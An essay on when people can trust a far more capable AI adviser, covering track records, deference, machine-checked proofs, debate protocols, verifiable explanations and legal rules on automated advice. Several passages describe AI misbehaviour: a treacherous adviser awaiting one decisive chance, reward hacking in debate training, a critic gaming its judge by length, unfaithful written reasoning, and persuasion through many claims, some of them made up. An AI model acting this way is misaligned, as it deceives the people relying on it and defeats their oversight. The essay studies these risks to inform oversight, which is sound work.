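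A court can also fine a company that sells a treacherous AI, which gives the company a reason to test its product carefully. But the threat of punishment, like the threat of dismissal, has no effect on an AI that doesn't care what happens to it. Copying also makes second opinions less useful. If one surgeon in 10,000 is treacherous, a patient who asks for a second opinion will almost certainly get it from an honest one, but if 10,000 hospitals use copies of the same treacherous AI, the patient can't get an honest second opinion from any of those copies.

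Pilots also build their records on cases that matter, because every passenger flight puts lives at risk. An AI can do this too, and DeepMind's model already has, since people on the Gulf coast needed to know where Isaias would land. Such a record would expose an adviser that betrays people at the first serious opportunity, but not one that waits for a single decisive opportunity.

### Decisions that leave no useful record

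Some decisions come up too rarely for anyone to learn much from the results. A government may face a decision about going to war only once in a generation, and even ten successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of 26%. Other results come too late. Someone who starts a pension at 25 on an AI's advice may not know until 65 whether the advice was good, and by then the company that made the AI will have replaced it many times.

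People may learn little from even a quick result if they can't see what would have happened otherwise. Forecasters can score a prediction of a hurricane's path by watching the storm, but they can't score advice to evacuate a city that way. If the mayor follows the advice and the city floods, nobody knows exactly how many people would have died if they had stayed. If the storm turns away, the advice may still have been right, because the danger was real when she gave the order. A bank that uses an AI to select borrowers has a similar problem, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

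Researchers can sometimes supply the missing comparison with an experiment. A hospital could randomly assign patients to the treatment an AI recommends or the one their doctor would have chosen. A country with one central bank can't run such an experiment on its interest rate. An AI might therefore earn a strong record as a forecaster and then start recommending policies, for which it has no comparable record.

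### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

People who agree that an adviser has earned their trust may still disagree about how to use its advice. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's view should replace a person's own reasons for a belief, much as Raz thought that a directive replaces reasons for action. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls the equivalent view about machines "AI Preemptionism" and explains how a track record can support it. If an adviser is right more often than the person it advises, she will be right most often by adopting its view outright, because mixing in her own reasons can lower her accuracy.

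Suppose an AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The AI is right and she is wrong on 28.5% of questions, and the reverse is true on 3.5%, so the AI is right in 89% of their disagreements. If all she knows is that they disagree, she should never overrule the AI.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that people who replace their own reasons in this way can get stuck with an authority that doesn't deserve their trust. For example, a company's AI adviser might recommend moving all its cash to a bank that nobody has heard of. The treasurer's sense that this is absurd may be her best evidence that something is wrong with the adviser, but on Zagzebski's view she should set it aside. A defender could reply that she should set aside only her opinions about where to keep the money, and can still treat an absurd recommendation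 as evidence that the adviser is unreliable. However, the recommendation seems absurd to her because of those same opinions.

Lange thinks such objections are stronger when the authority is an AI. People can often spot a failing human expert because she contradicts herself or departs from the standards of her field, but an AI gives fewer of these signs. Users may also assume that an AI with an impressive record has already considered whatever they know.

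Lange therefore prefers a total-evidence view, on which the AI's answer is one reason among others. People should still normally defer to an AI that has proved itself. But they should withhold or reconsider their trust if the question is outside the area where others have validated the AI, if the AI shows bias or keeps making errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or if they know something that the AI probably didn't take into account. A forecaster who applied this list would not have used the European model for wind speed merely because it predicted positions well.

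Which view gives better results depends on whether the person knows anything that the AI's answer leaves out. Suppose an AI's estimate of where a storm will cross the coast is typically off by 100 miles and a forecaster's by 140. If their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average gives the AI about two-thirds of the weight and is typically off by about 81 miles. The benefit shrinks if the AI and the forecaster tend to make the same errors. Once the correlation between their errors reaches 100/140, or about 0.71, the forecaster does best to ignore her own estimate, as Zagzebski would advise.

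The 2026 hurricane season offers some support for both views. Through early September, DeepMind's model predicted storm positions better than any other publicly available model or blend of models. The best wind speed forecasts came from a blend that weights several models by past performance and corrects their biases.

An organisation can turn the total-evidence view into a formula. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes that it should adopt

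α × (the AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (the reference recommendation),

where the reference comes from a process that the organisation has validated independently, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.8, the AI recommends 100 hospital beds and the usual planning method recommends 60, the hospital provides 92. The weight depends mainly on the AI's proven reliability and the risks of relying on it, not on how confident it claims to be.

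In Dixon's simulations, adjusting α over time worked best except when the AI was persistently poor. In that case, a simpler rule that moved quickly back towards the reference did better. An adviser that is reliable only when the stakes are low could still earn a high α and keep much of it when the stakes rise. Dixon's rule offers some protection because it also depends on how serious the consequences could be.

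The total-evidence view leaves a person some control over each decision, because her own reasons can change the outcome, whereas on Zagzebski's view she controls only which adviser to trust and for how long. But the difference is small for someone who knows little about the question. If a layperson's guess about the landfall were typically off by 1,000 miles, it should get only about 1% of the weight, and her final estimate would be almost identical to the AI's.

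The people in the first step of the argument can't judge the recommendation at all, so they are in this position. Lange's reasons for withholding trust may help them more than the right to weigh evidence they don't have, because some of these reasons take no expertise to apply. A mother who can't tell whether a dose is right can still ask whether anyone has tested the AI on four-year-olds. A nurse can ask the same question, provided she isn't afraid to challenge an adviser with a perfect record.

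## Justifications that a weaker reviewer can verify

The third reply to the argument about authority is that people may not need a reason to trust an AI adviser, such as a good record. A shopkeeper can accept a correct sum from a known swindler because she can add up the figures herself. If an AI had to support each recommendation with reasons that a weaker reviewer could verify, people could use its advice in the same way, even if it were far more capable than they were and aimed to deceive them. The first step of the argument, that people cannot evaluate the advice, would then be false for every recommendation that passed review.

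### Proofs that a computer checks

This already works in mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. A weaker model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

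On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, a few hours apart. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains it with two formulas for a square table of numbers. Both formulas multiply one number from each row, never using a column twice, and combine the products from every possible choice. For a table with the rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc* and the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but the theorem shows that no method built only from additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent.

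*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof of VP≠VNP has 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean, and that OpenAI's has 440,000 lines. When 张 described Anthropic's proof in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026), no mathematician had yet gone through all of it by hand. People could still rely on it because a computer had checked every step.

To prove in Lean that the square of an odd number is odd, an author first defines a number *n* as odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. The author then states the theorem and shows that if *n* = 2*k* + 1, then *n*² = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, which has the required form. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Slides by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, include a failed attempt to show that 3 is odd by taking *k* to be 2. Lean rejects it because 2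 × 2 + 1 is 5.

The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the steps, so the author's honesty doesn't matter. "You only need to trust the small kernel," de Moura tells his audience. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and an AI that tries everything until something passes might find that bug. But Lean has several independent kernels, and sceptics can write their own, so a false proof would have to get past all of them. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the Navier–Stokes result. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that anyone can repeat the check without trusting the company.

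### Whether the theorem says what people meant

Lean's kernel can't check whether a theorem means what its readers think it means. If an author defines a "calm" fluid so strictly that no fluid qualifies, the kernel will accept a proof that every calm fluid explodes, because there is no counterexample.

The details of a theorem's statement matter even when nobody has made a mistake. In some number systems, plus and minus have the same effect, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. 新智元 notes that in those systems mathematicians need a different formula to separate VP from VNP. Someone who wants to use the theorem must therefore know which numbers it covers. Similarly, OpenAI's theorem about fluids includes an outside force, which the official prize question allows but a reader of the headlines might not expect.

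Readers discussed these risks in the comments on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. One thought a misstated theorem was more likely than a bug in Lean. Another warned that people who don't know Lean can't know what they have formalised. If an AI writes both the proof and the formal statement, managers who can't read the statement still have to trust the AI or a colleague who knows Lean.

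People still have much less to check, because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 450 days. The theorem fits in a sentence: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A reader should also check that the proof has no gaps or unusual assumptions. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and leaves nothing unproved, both of which Lean can confirm automatically.

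The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. This kind of check shows that a theorem is true but not why. That may disappoint a mathematician, but it is enough for an official who only needs to know whether she can rely on a claim.

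### Questioning a prover who may be lying

A reviewer can sometimes verify more by asking questions than by reading a finished proof. In the 1980s, computer scientists including Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying.

Suppose an AI claims that two railway networks, each with 1,000 stations, have different layouts, so that no renaming of the stations would turn one into the other. There are too many possible renamings to try them all. But an official can secretly toss a coin to choose one of the networks, redraw it with the stations moved and renamed, and ask the AI which one it is. If the layouts differ, a powerful enough AI can always tell. If they are the same, the new map contains no clue and the AI can only guess, so it has a 50% chance of answering one question correctly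 but less than a one in a million chance of answering 20 correctly.

The official can then be almost certain that the layouts differ, even though she can't point to a difference. She needs only a coin toss that the AI can't see, and no special knowledge of networks.

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that by questioning a prover, a weak reviewer can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take far longer than anyone could wait. Such problems include whether a player can force a win in many board games with a limited number of moves. So the reviewer could in principle verify a claim about a chess position without reading billions of move sequences, although the prover might need far more computing power than Deep Blue had. The reviewer can also verify the value of a matrix's permanent this way, even though the permanent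 is hard to compute.

These methods work only for questions with an exact mathematical definition, so a minister couldn't use them to check an AI's advice on a hospital budget.

### A debate about a software change

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed extending the idea to ordinary questions through debate. A second, equally capable AI looks for faults in the first one's answer, and a person decides which AI wins. Developers reward the winner, so each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

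Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a debate over a large change to a company's software.

1. The first AI submits the new code.
2. The second AI claims that one function in it gives the wrong result for a certain input.
3. The first AI goes through what the function does with that input, step by step, and argues that the result is right.
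4. The second AI picks one of those steps, where the function relies on a library of ready-made code, and claims that the library doesn't work as described.
5. The first AI cites the library's documentation.
6. The second AI replies that the company's live system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.
7. The judge looks up which version is installed, and decides the debate.

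The judge never has to read the new code. If each challenge narrows the dispute to one of ten parts, six challenges narrow a million-step argument to a single step. However, the method relies on the second AI to find the mistake, and the debate has to end with a question the judge can answer.

### How well people and AIs judge debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in experiments with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People first chose between a true and a false statement. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false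 belief about the general topic. They also tested AI models as judges, but did not give them such beliefs.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

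Other participants questioned a single AI that argued for one statement, which was sometimes true and sometimes false. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could explain. This setup is closer to ordinary AI advice, in which one system defends its own recommendation and nobody argues against it.

Debate therefore helped people, but individual judges still got more than 40% of answers wrong. Confidence was some guide to accuracy. After a debate, 75% of the answers people gave with at least 85% confidence were correct, but these made up only about 28% of all answers. Discussing the debate in a group didn't make people any more accurate than they were after reading it.

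Carro and colleagues recount that earlier results were also mixed. Debate worked well when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but not consistently when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Long exchanges may not be necessary. In the programming and logic experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

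Debate may be more useful for training AIs than for judging a single answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers for training.

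But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining some objections fully. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce this kind of cheating unless developers restrict the players.

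### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An AI can also win a debate with a false argument if its opponent knows there is a mistake but can't find it. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it appeared in debate experiments.

Suppose an AI claims that a 600-digit number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. In fact it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal what divides it. The AI splits the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. Its opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false. But nobody has published a practical way to find the divisors of such a number on an ordinary computer. If the opponent picks a range at random, it has at most a one in 500 chance of picking one that contains a divisor.

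Here the judge could run the quick test herself. In an argument about a new drug or a budget, she may have no such test, and if the opponent finds no mistake, she can't tell whether there is one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the opponent doesn't have to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the example, the estimator could give each range a 99.8% chance of containing no divisor. The prover doesn't know where the divisors are either, so it can't reliably show that any of these figures is wrong, and it loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover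 without much more computing power.

This protection can also make an honest prover lose. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent steps, all of them correct, and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is then only 37%. An honest prover can count on winning only if it has a "stable" argument, one that small changes in these probabilities wouldn't overturn. For example, a programmer might supply many overlapping tests, so that a doubt about any one of them hardly matters. The researchers consider this requirement fair for questions that people judge imprecisely, because they think an argument is suspect if it needs a thousand vague judgements to be exactly right.

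An earlier version of their paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition. Checking proofs in Lean is meant to prevent such errors.

### Explanations that people can verify

Most AI explanations are neither Lean proofs nor debates. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and highlights the route, anyone can check whether the route crosses a wall. Without the route, a person has to solve the maze herself or trust the AI.

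Fok and Weld compared the results of earlier studies on 29 tasks. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they also did so without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, which may have made the pattern look neater than it is.

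Reasons that people can verify make even a poor adviser useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI only 10%. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she can use its answer in those cases and her own in the rest, and get 82% right without ever having to trust it.

An explanation can help a reviewer verify an answer even if it doesn't describe how the AI found it. A route through a maze is just as useful if the AI found it by luck. But when people can't verify the answer, they may treat the AI's account of its reasoning as evidence that the answer is sound, and this account can be wrong. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

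Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, worry that this written reasoning makes people defer to AI, because it looks like careful human thought. They cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click a link to check the source. They recommend discouraging people from asking models for reasons at all. That seems too strong when the reasons can be checked. If an AI recommends a drug dose and shows its arithmetic, a pharmacist can catch a misplaced decimal point whether or not the AI really used that arithmetic.

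### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can also succeed by being persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people's views on British policy questions by an average of 8.3 percentage points, and AI moved those views by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

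AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it made only about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell which persuaders were making things up, and they responded to quantity, like the judge in Kenton and colleagues' early experiments.

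Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a decline months later offers little protection if someone signs an order on the day of the conversation.

These results make it risky to require only that an AI's plans be understandable. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky objected that this rule sounds simple in English, but building it into an AI would require a formal measure of understanding. Explanations chosen to score well on that measure could have side effects like the fatal diagnosis in his earlier example. Other measures fail in different ways; for example, an AI that aimed for satisfied users might persuade them to take drugs.

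Yudkowsky's objection is strong when an explanation is judged by its effect on a person, but much weaker when it is judged by a fixed procedure such as a proof checker, which has no beliefs or feelings for an AI to influence. The AI could still mislead people about what the checker verified, so they need to read the formal statement themselves or have someone independent explain it.

### A proof, a patch and a peace treaty

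The table shows how much of three kinds of recommendation people could accept without trusting the AI.

| Recommendation | What a computer can certify | What people can look up or test | What remains uncertain or a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | Every step follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement matches the intended question | Whether the theorem is worth knowing |
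| A software patch | No input can trigger the flaw, under stated assumptions | Which library version is installed, and how fast the program runs | Whether the requirements include everything that matters |
| A peace treaty | The payments add up and no two deadlines conflict | Whether troops have left an area | Whether both sides will keep their word, and whether peace is worth the concessions |

Formal verification already has uses outside mathematics. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) mentions proving that a set of security policies is consistent and achieves its purpose under certain assumptions, and proving that a contract written as computer code limits a party's liability to a fixed sum. Cook considers these problems easier than formalising mathematical research.

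Suppose a hospital's database has a flaw that lets an attacker read patients' records by sending an overlong request. An AI supplies a patch and a proof that no request, whatever its length, can now do this. The hospital can check the proof, so it doesn't have to trust the AI on that point. But the proof assumes that the hardware and libraries work as described, and it covers only the property that someone wrote down. An attacker might still learn something from how long the database takes to answer. Engineers have to think of this risk before they can add a requirement about timing and ask for a new proof.

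Suppose an AI proposes a treaty under which one country withdraws from a province in three stages while the other lifts a blockade. A computer can confirm that each stage leaves enough time for the next. Given figures for how much each government values the province, trade and peace, it can also prove that neither would gain by breaking the treaty. But those figures are guesses about people, so a certificate for the treaty would show only that, if the guesses are right, neither government would gain by breaking it.

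Debate doesn't remove this difficulty. The debate over the software ended with a question about which version was installed, which the judge could look up. A debate over the treaty might end with whether a certain general will obey an order to withdraw next spring. The judge can't look that up, and the general may not know yet either. As Fok and Weld point out, predictions about people depend partly on chance and on facts that neither the AI nor the person can see. Even a perfectly honest AI could give only a probability, such as 70%, and the treaty's success or failure would hardly show whether that figure was right.

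Value judgements are hard to certify for another reason. Fok and Weld draw on psychologists' research into how groups reach agreement. One member can convince the others of the answer to a mathematical puzzle because they share rules and can recognise a solution. But people share no rules for deciding how many years of peace would justify giving up a province.

People need the AI less for this part of the decision, since it depends on what they themselves care about. But they need the AI to keep these value judgments separate from its forecasts. If the AI gives the treaty a "success score" of 82 out of 100, the number may combine the chance of war with the AI's own view of how much the province matters. A minister who saw only the score would be deferring to the AI on both the chance of war and the province's importance.

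### The cost of insisting on proof

Justifications that a computer can check are becoming easier to produce. Translating the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean took less than a fifth as long as finding it. But accepting only advice that comes with such a justification would still exclude much good advice. The forecasts from DeepMind's hurricane model come without reasons that a forecaster could verify. A forecasting centre that required such reasons would have had to ignore the best position forecasts of the 2026 season.

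Whether the rule is worth this loss depends on how much harm bad advice could do. Suppose a certified plan is worth 60, and an uncertified plan is worth 100 if it turns out well. The table shows how likely the uncertified plan must be to turn out badly before the certified plan is better on average.

| Loss if the uncertified plan is bad | Highest acceptable chance that it is bad |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20% |
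| 1,000 | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.04% |

In the first row, almost any decent adviser would be good enough without a certificate. In the last row, a record of 10,000 similar cases without a failure would be barely enough, since it puts the failure rate below about 0.03%. But few decisions with such high stakes have 10,000 precedents, so the case for requiring proof is strongest in that row.

A certificate can also make a plan look safer than it is. Officials who learn that a computer has checked all 400 clauses of a treaty may feel reassured about the war, even though the computer checked only the dates and sums. As with any partial check, the AI still chooses among the plans that pass, and two treaties that both pass can leave very different people in charge of the province.

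A government could require proof for the parts of a plan that can be proved, and rely on its own judgement or the AI's track record for the rest. If it refused all AI advice that came without proof, it couldn't use an AI's forecast of whether a ceasefire will hold. It would have to rely on its diplomats, who can't prove their forecasts either.

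## When laws and rules treat advice as a decision

Courts and regulators often have to determine whether a recommendation is only advice, because the law protects people more strongly against decisions than against opinions. Their rules use different tests, and each would treat a highly capable AI adviser differently.

### A credit score that counts as a decision

A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores how likely people are to repay. The woman, whom the court papers call OQ, asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and erase any entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It added that it only sent information to its partners, and that they made the actual decisions.

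This defence depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If SCHUFA only helped the lender prepare a decision, Article 22 didn't apply to SCHUFA.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected the defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability of repayment. This score was automated, because software produced it from personal data. A German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low, so the score also affected OQ significantly. The CJEU concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

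The judges also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. OQ couldn't demand that information from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. She might be able to demand it from the lender, but lenders generally don't have it. Two companies could therefore divide the work so that neither had to explain the refusal. German law had a similar gap, since it regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

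This reasoning is close to the equivalence claim, because the court looked at what the score did to applicants rather than at who had the right to refuse them. But the lender also has power, because it chose to use the score and set the cutoff. The German court's finding covers only refusals, so if a good score doesn't guarantee a loan, the score works more like a veto than like full control. The gap in protection concerns who can explain a refusal, and that party may not be the one who controls it.

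Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank but only information at another. The finding is also hard to interpret. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be copying the score, or they may have files that would have led them to refuse 90 of the 98 even without the score.

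Once Article 22 applies, a company may use the score only if a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include a right to have a human intervene and a right to contest the result. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that the company must also explain clearly how it used the person's data, and that giving them a formula is not enough. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could automate decisions needed for a contract even when a human could make them.

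### Software whose reasoning a clinician can review

US law asks whether a professional could judge the advice, instead of how often people follow it. In December 2016, Congress added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which takes some software for clinicians out of the legal definition of a medical device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list its four criteria:

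1. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's test results or published guidelines.
3. It must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It must be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

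The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these criteria in its nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, published on January 6, 2026 and reissued on January 29. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language how the software works, which data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data.

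Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its recommendation. The FDA intends to oversee a program that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements and calls for immediate action, but it doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against one that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant, if doctors use it to plan ahead. In its guidance, the FDA explains that people rely too much on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry, and cites a single conference paper from 2004. Shaw and Nave's experiments with a 30-second limit suggest that the effect of haste is less straightforward, but a lack of time prevents doctors from reviewing a recommendation whether or not it also makes them rely on the software too much.

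The fourth criterion concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so its legal status doesn't change if a doctor never opens the explanation. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the outcome depended on lenders' habits. Much of the information that the FDA recommends describes the software's general reliability. A doctor who follows a program because it did well in a study of 20,000 patients is relying on its track record. But the FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the particular patient.

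Software that gives a single specific instruction normally fails the third criterion, because it directs the clinician's judgement. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is sensible, since adding bad alternatives wouldn't help anyone. However, someone has to judge that the alternatives are bad, and when an AI adviser is very capable, people might have to rely on it for that judgement too.

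Software that fails a criterion is still legal to sell, but it counts as a device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. A regulator then does the checking that the doctor can't. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device even if its explanations are good.

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, such as chatbots. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes a possible framework in which risk is higher when a wrong answer could do more harm, and rises as the software goes from informing people to directing them and then to acting. The FDA noted that an answer can direct a patient even if it avoids the word "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback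 on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is also considering whether tools for patients are riskier because patients may be less able to judge whether an answer is reliable.

None of this is policy yet. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal rules could be months or years away.

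### Influence and oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, marking exams and assessing credit. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must do something limited, such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has finished, or preparing material for an assessment. A program that sorts job applications by language could qualify.

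Any listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A credit score is a profile, so SCHUFA would not qualify for this exemption by arguing that it only supplies information. For other listed systems, the company that sells the AI first assesses whether it is exempt and must document its reasons. The company therefore judges its own product's influence before any customer has used it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Developers must also provide the system in a way that helps overseers stay aware of "automation bias", which the Act defines as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. The Act mentions this danger particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations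 for decisions, so its drafters evidently didn't consider advice safe merely because a human makes the decision.

Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

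Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as hiring and credit, they would start by December 2027 at the latest.

### A risk score at a sentencing hearing

In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. It rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because he couldn't challenge the program's accuracy while the company kept its method secret.

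In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge who considers a score must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must include a warning that the method is secret and that the score describes groups of offenders, not the individual. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

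The sentencing judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, but his word is weak evidence that the score had no effect. Suppose he had four years in mind, saw the score, and settled on six. The seriousness of the crime might well justify either sentence, so he could give independent reasons for six years without noticing that the score had influenced him. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. A judge may find this distinction hard to apply to her own thinking, even though it is clear in principle.

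The court answered the objection about secrecy by saying that Loomis could check the questions, his answers and his criminal record, even though he couldn't check how the program combined them. Checking these can reveal a conviction that belongs to somebody else, but not a badly chosen formula.

### An advisory that pilots must obey

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued an instruction to climb. The crew followed the controller. The cargo plane's TCAS issued an instruction to descend, and its crew obeyed. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

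TCAS tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals. If a collision seems likely within seconds, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb, descend or otherwise adjust vertical speed. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one goes up when the other goes down. This works only if neither crew does the opposite of its advisory. A pilot who stops to evaluate the advisory, or follows the controller's advice instead, can cause a fatal collision with an aircraft whose crew obeyed theirs.

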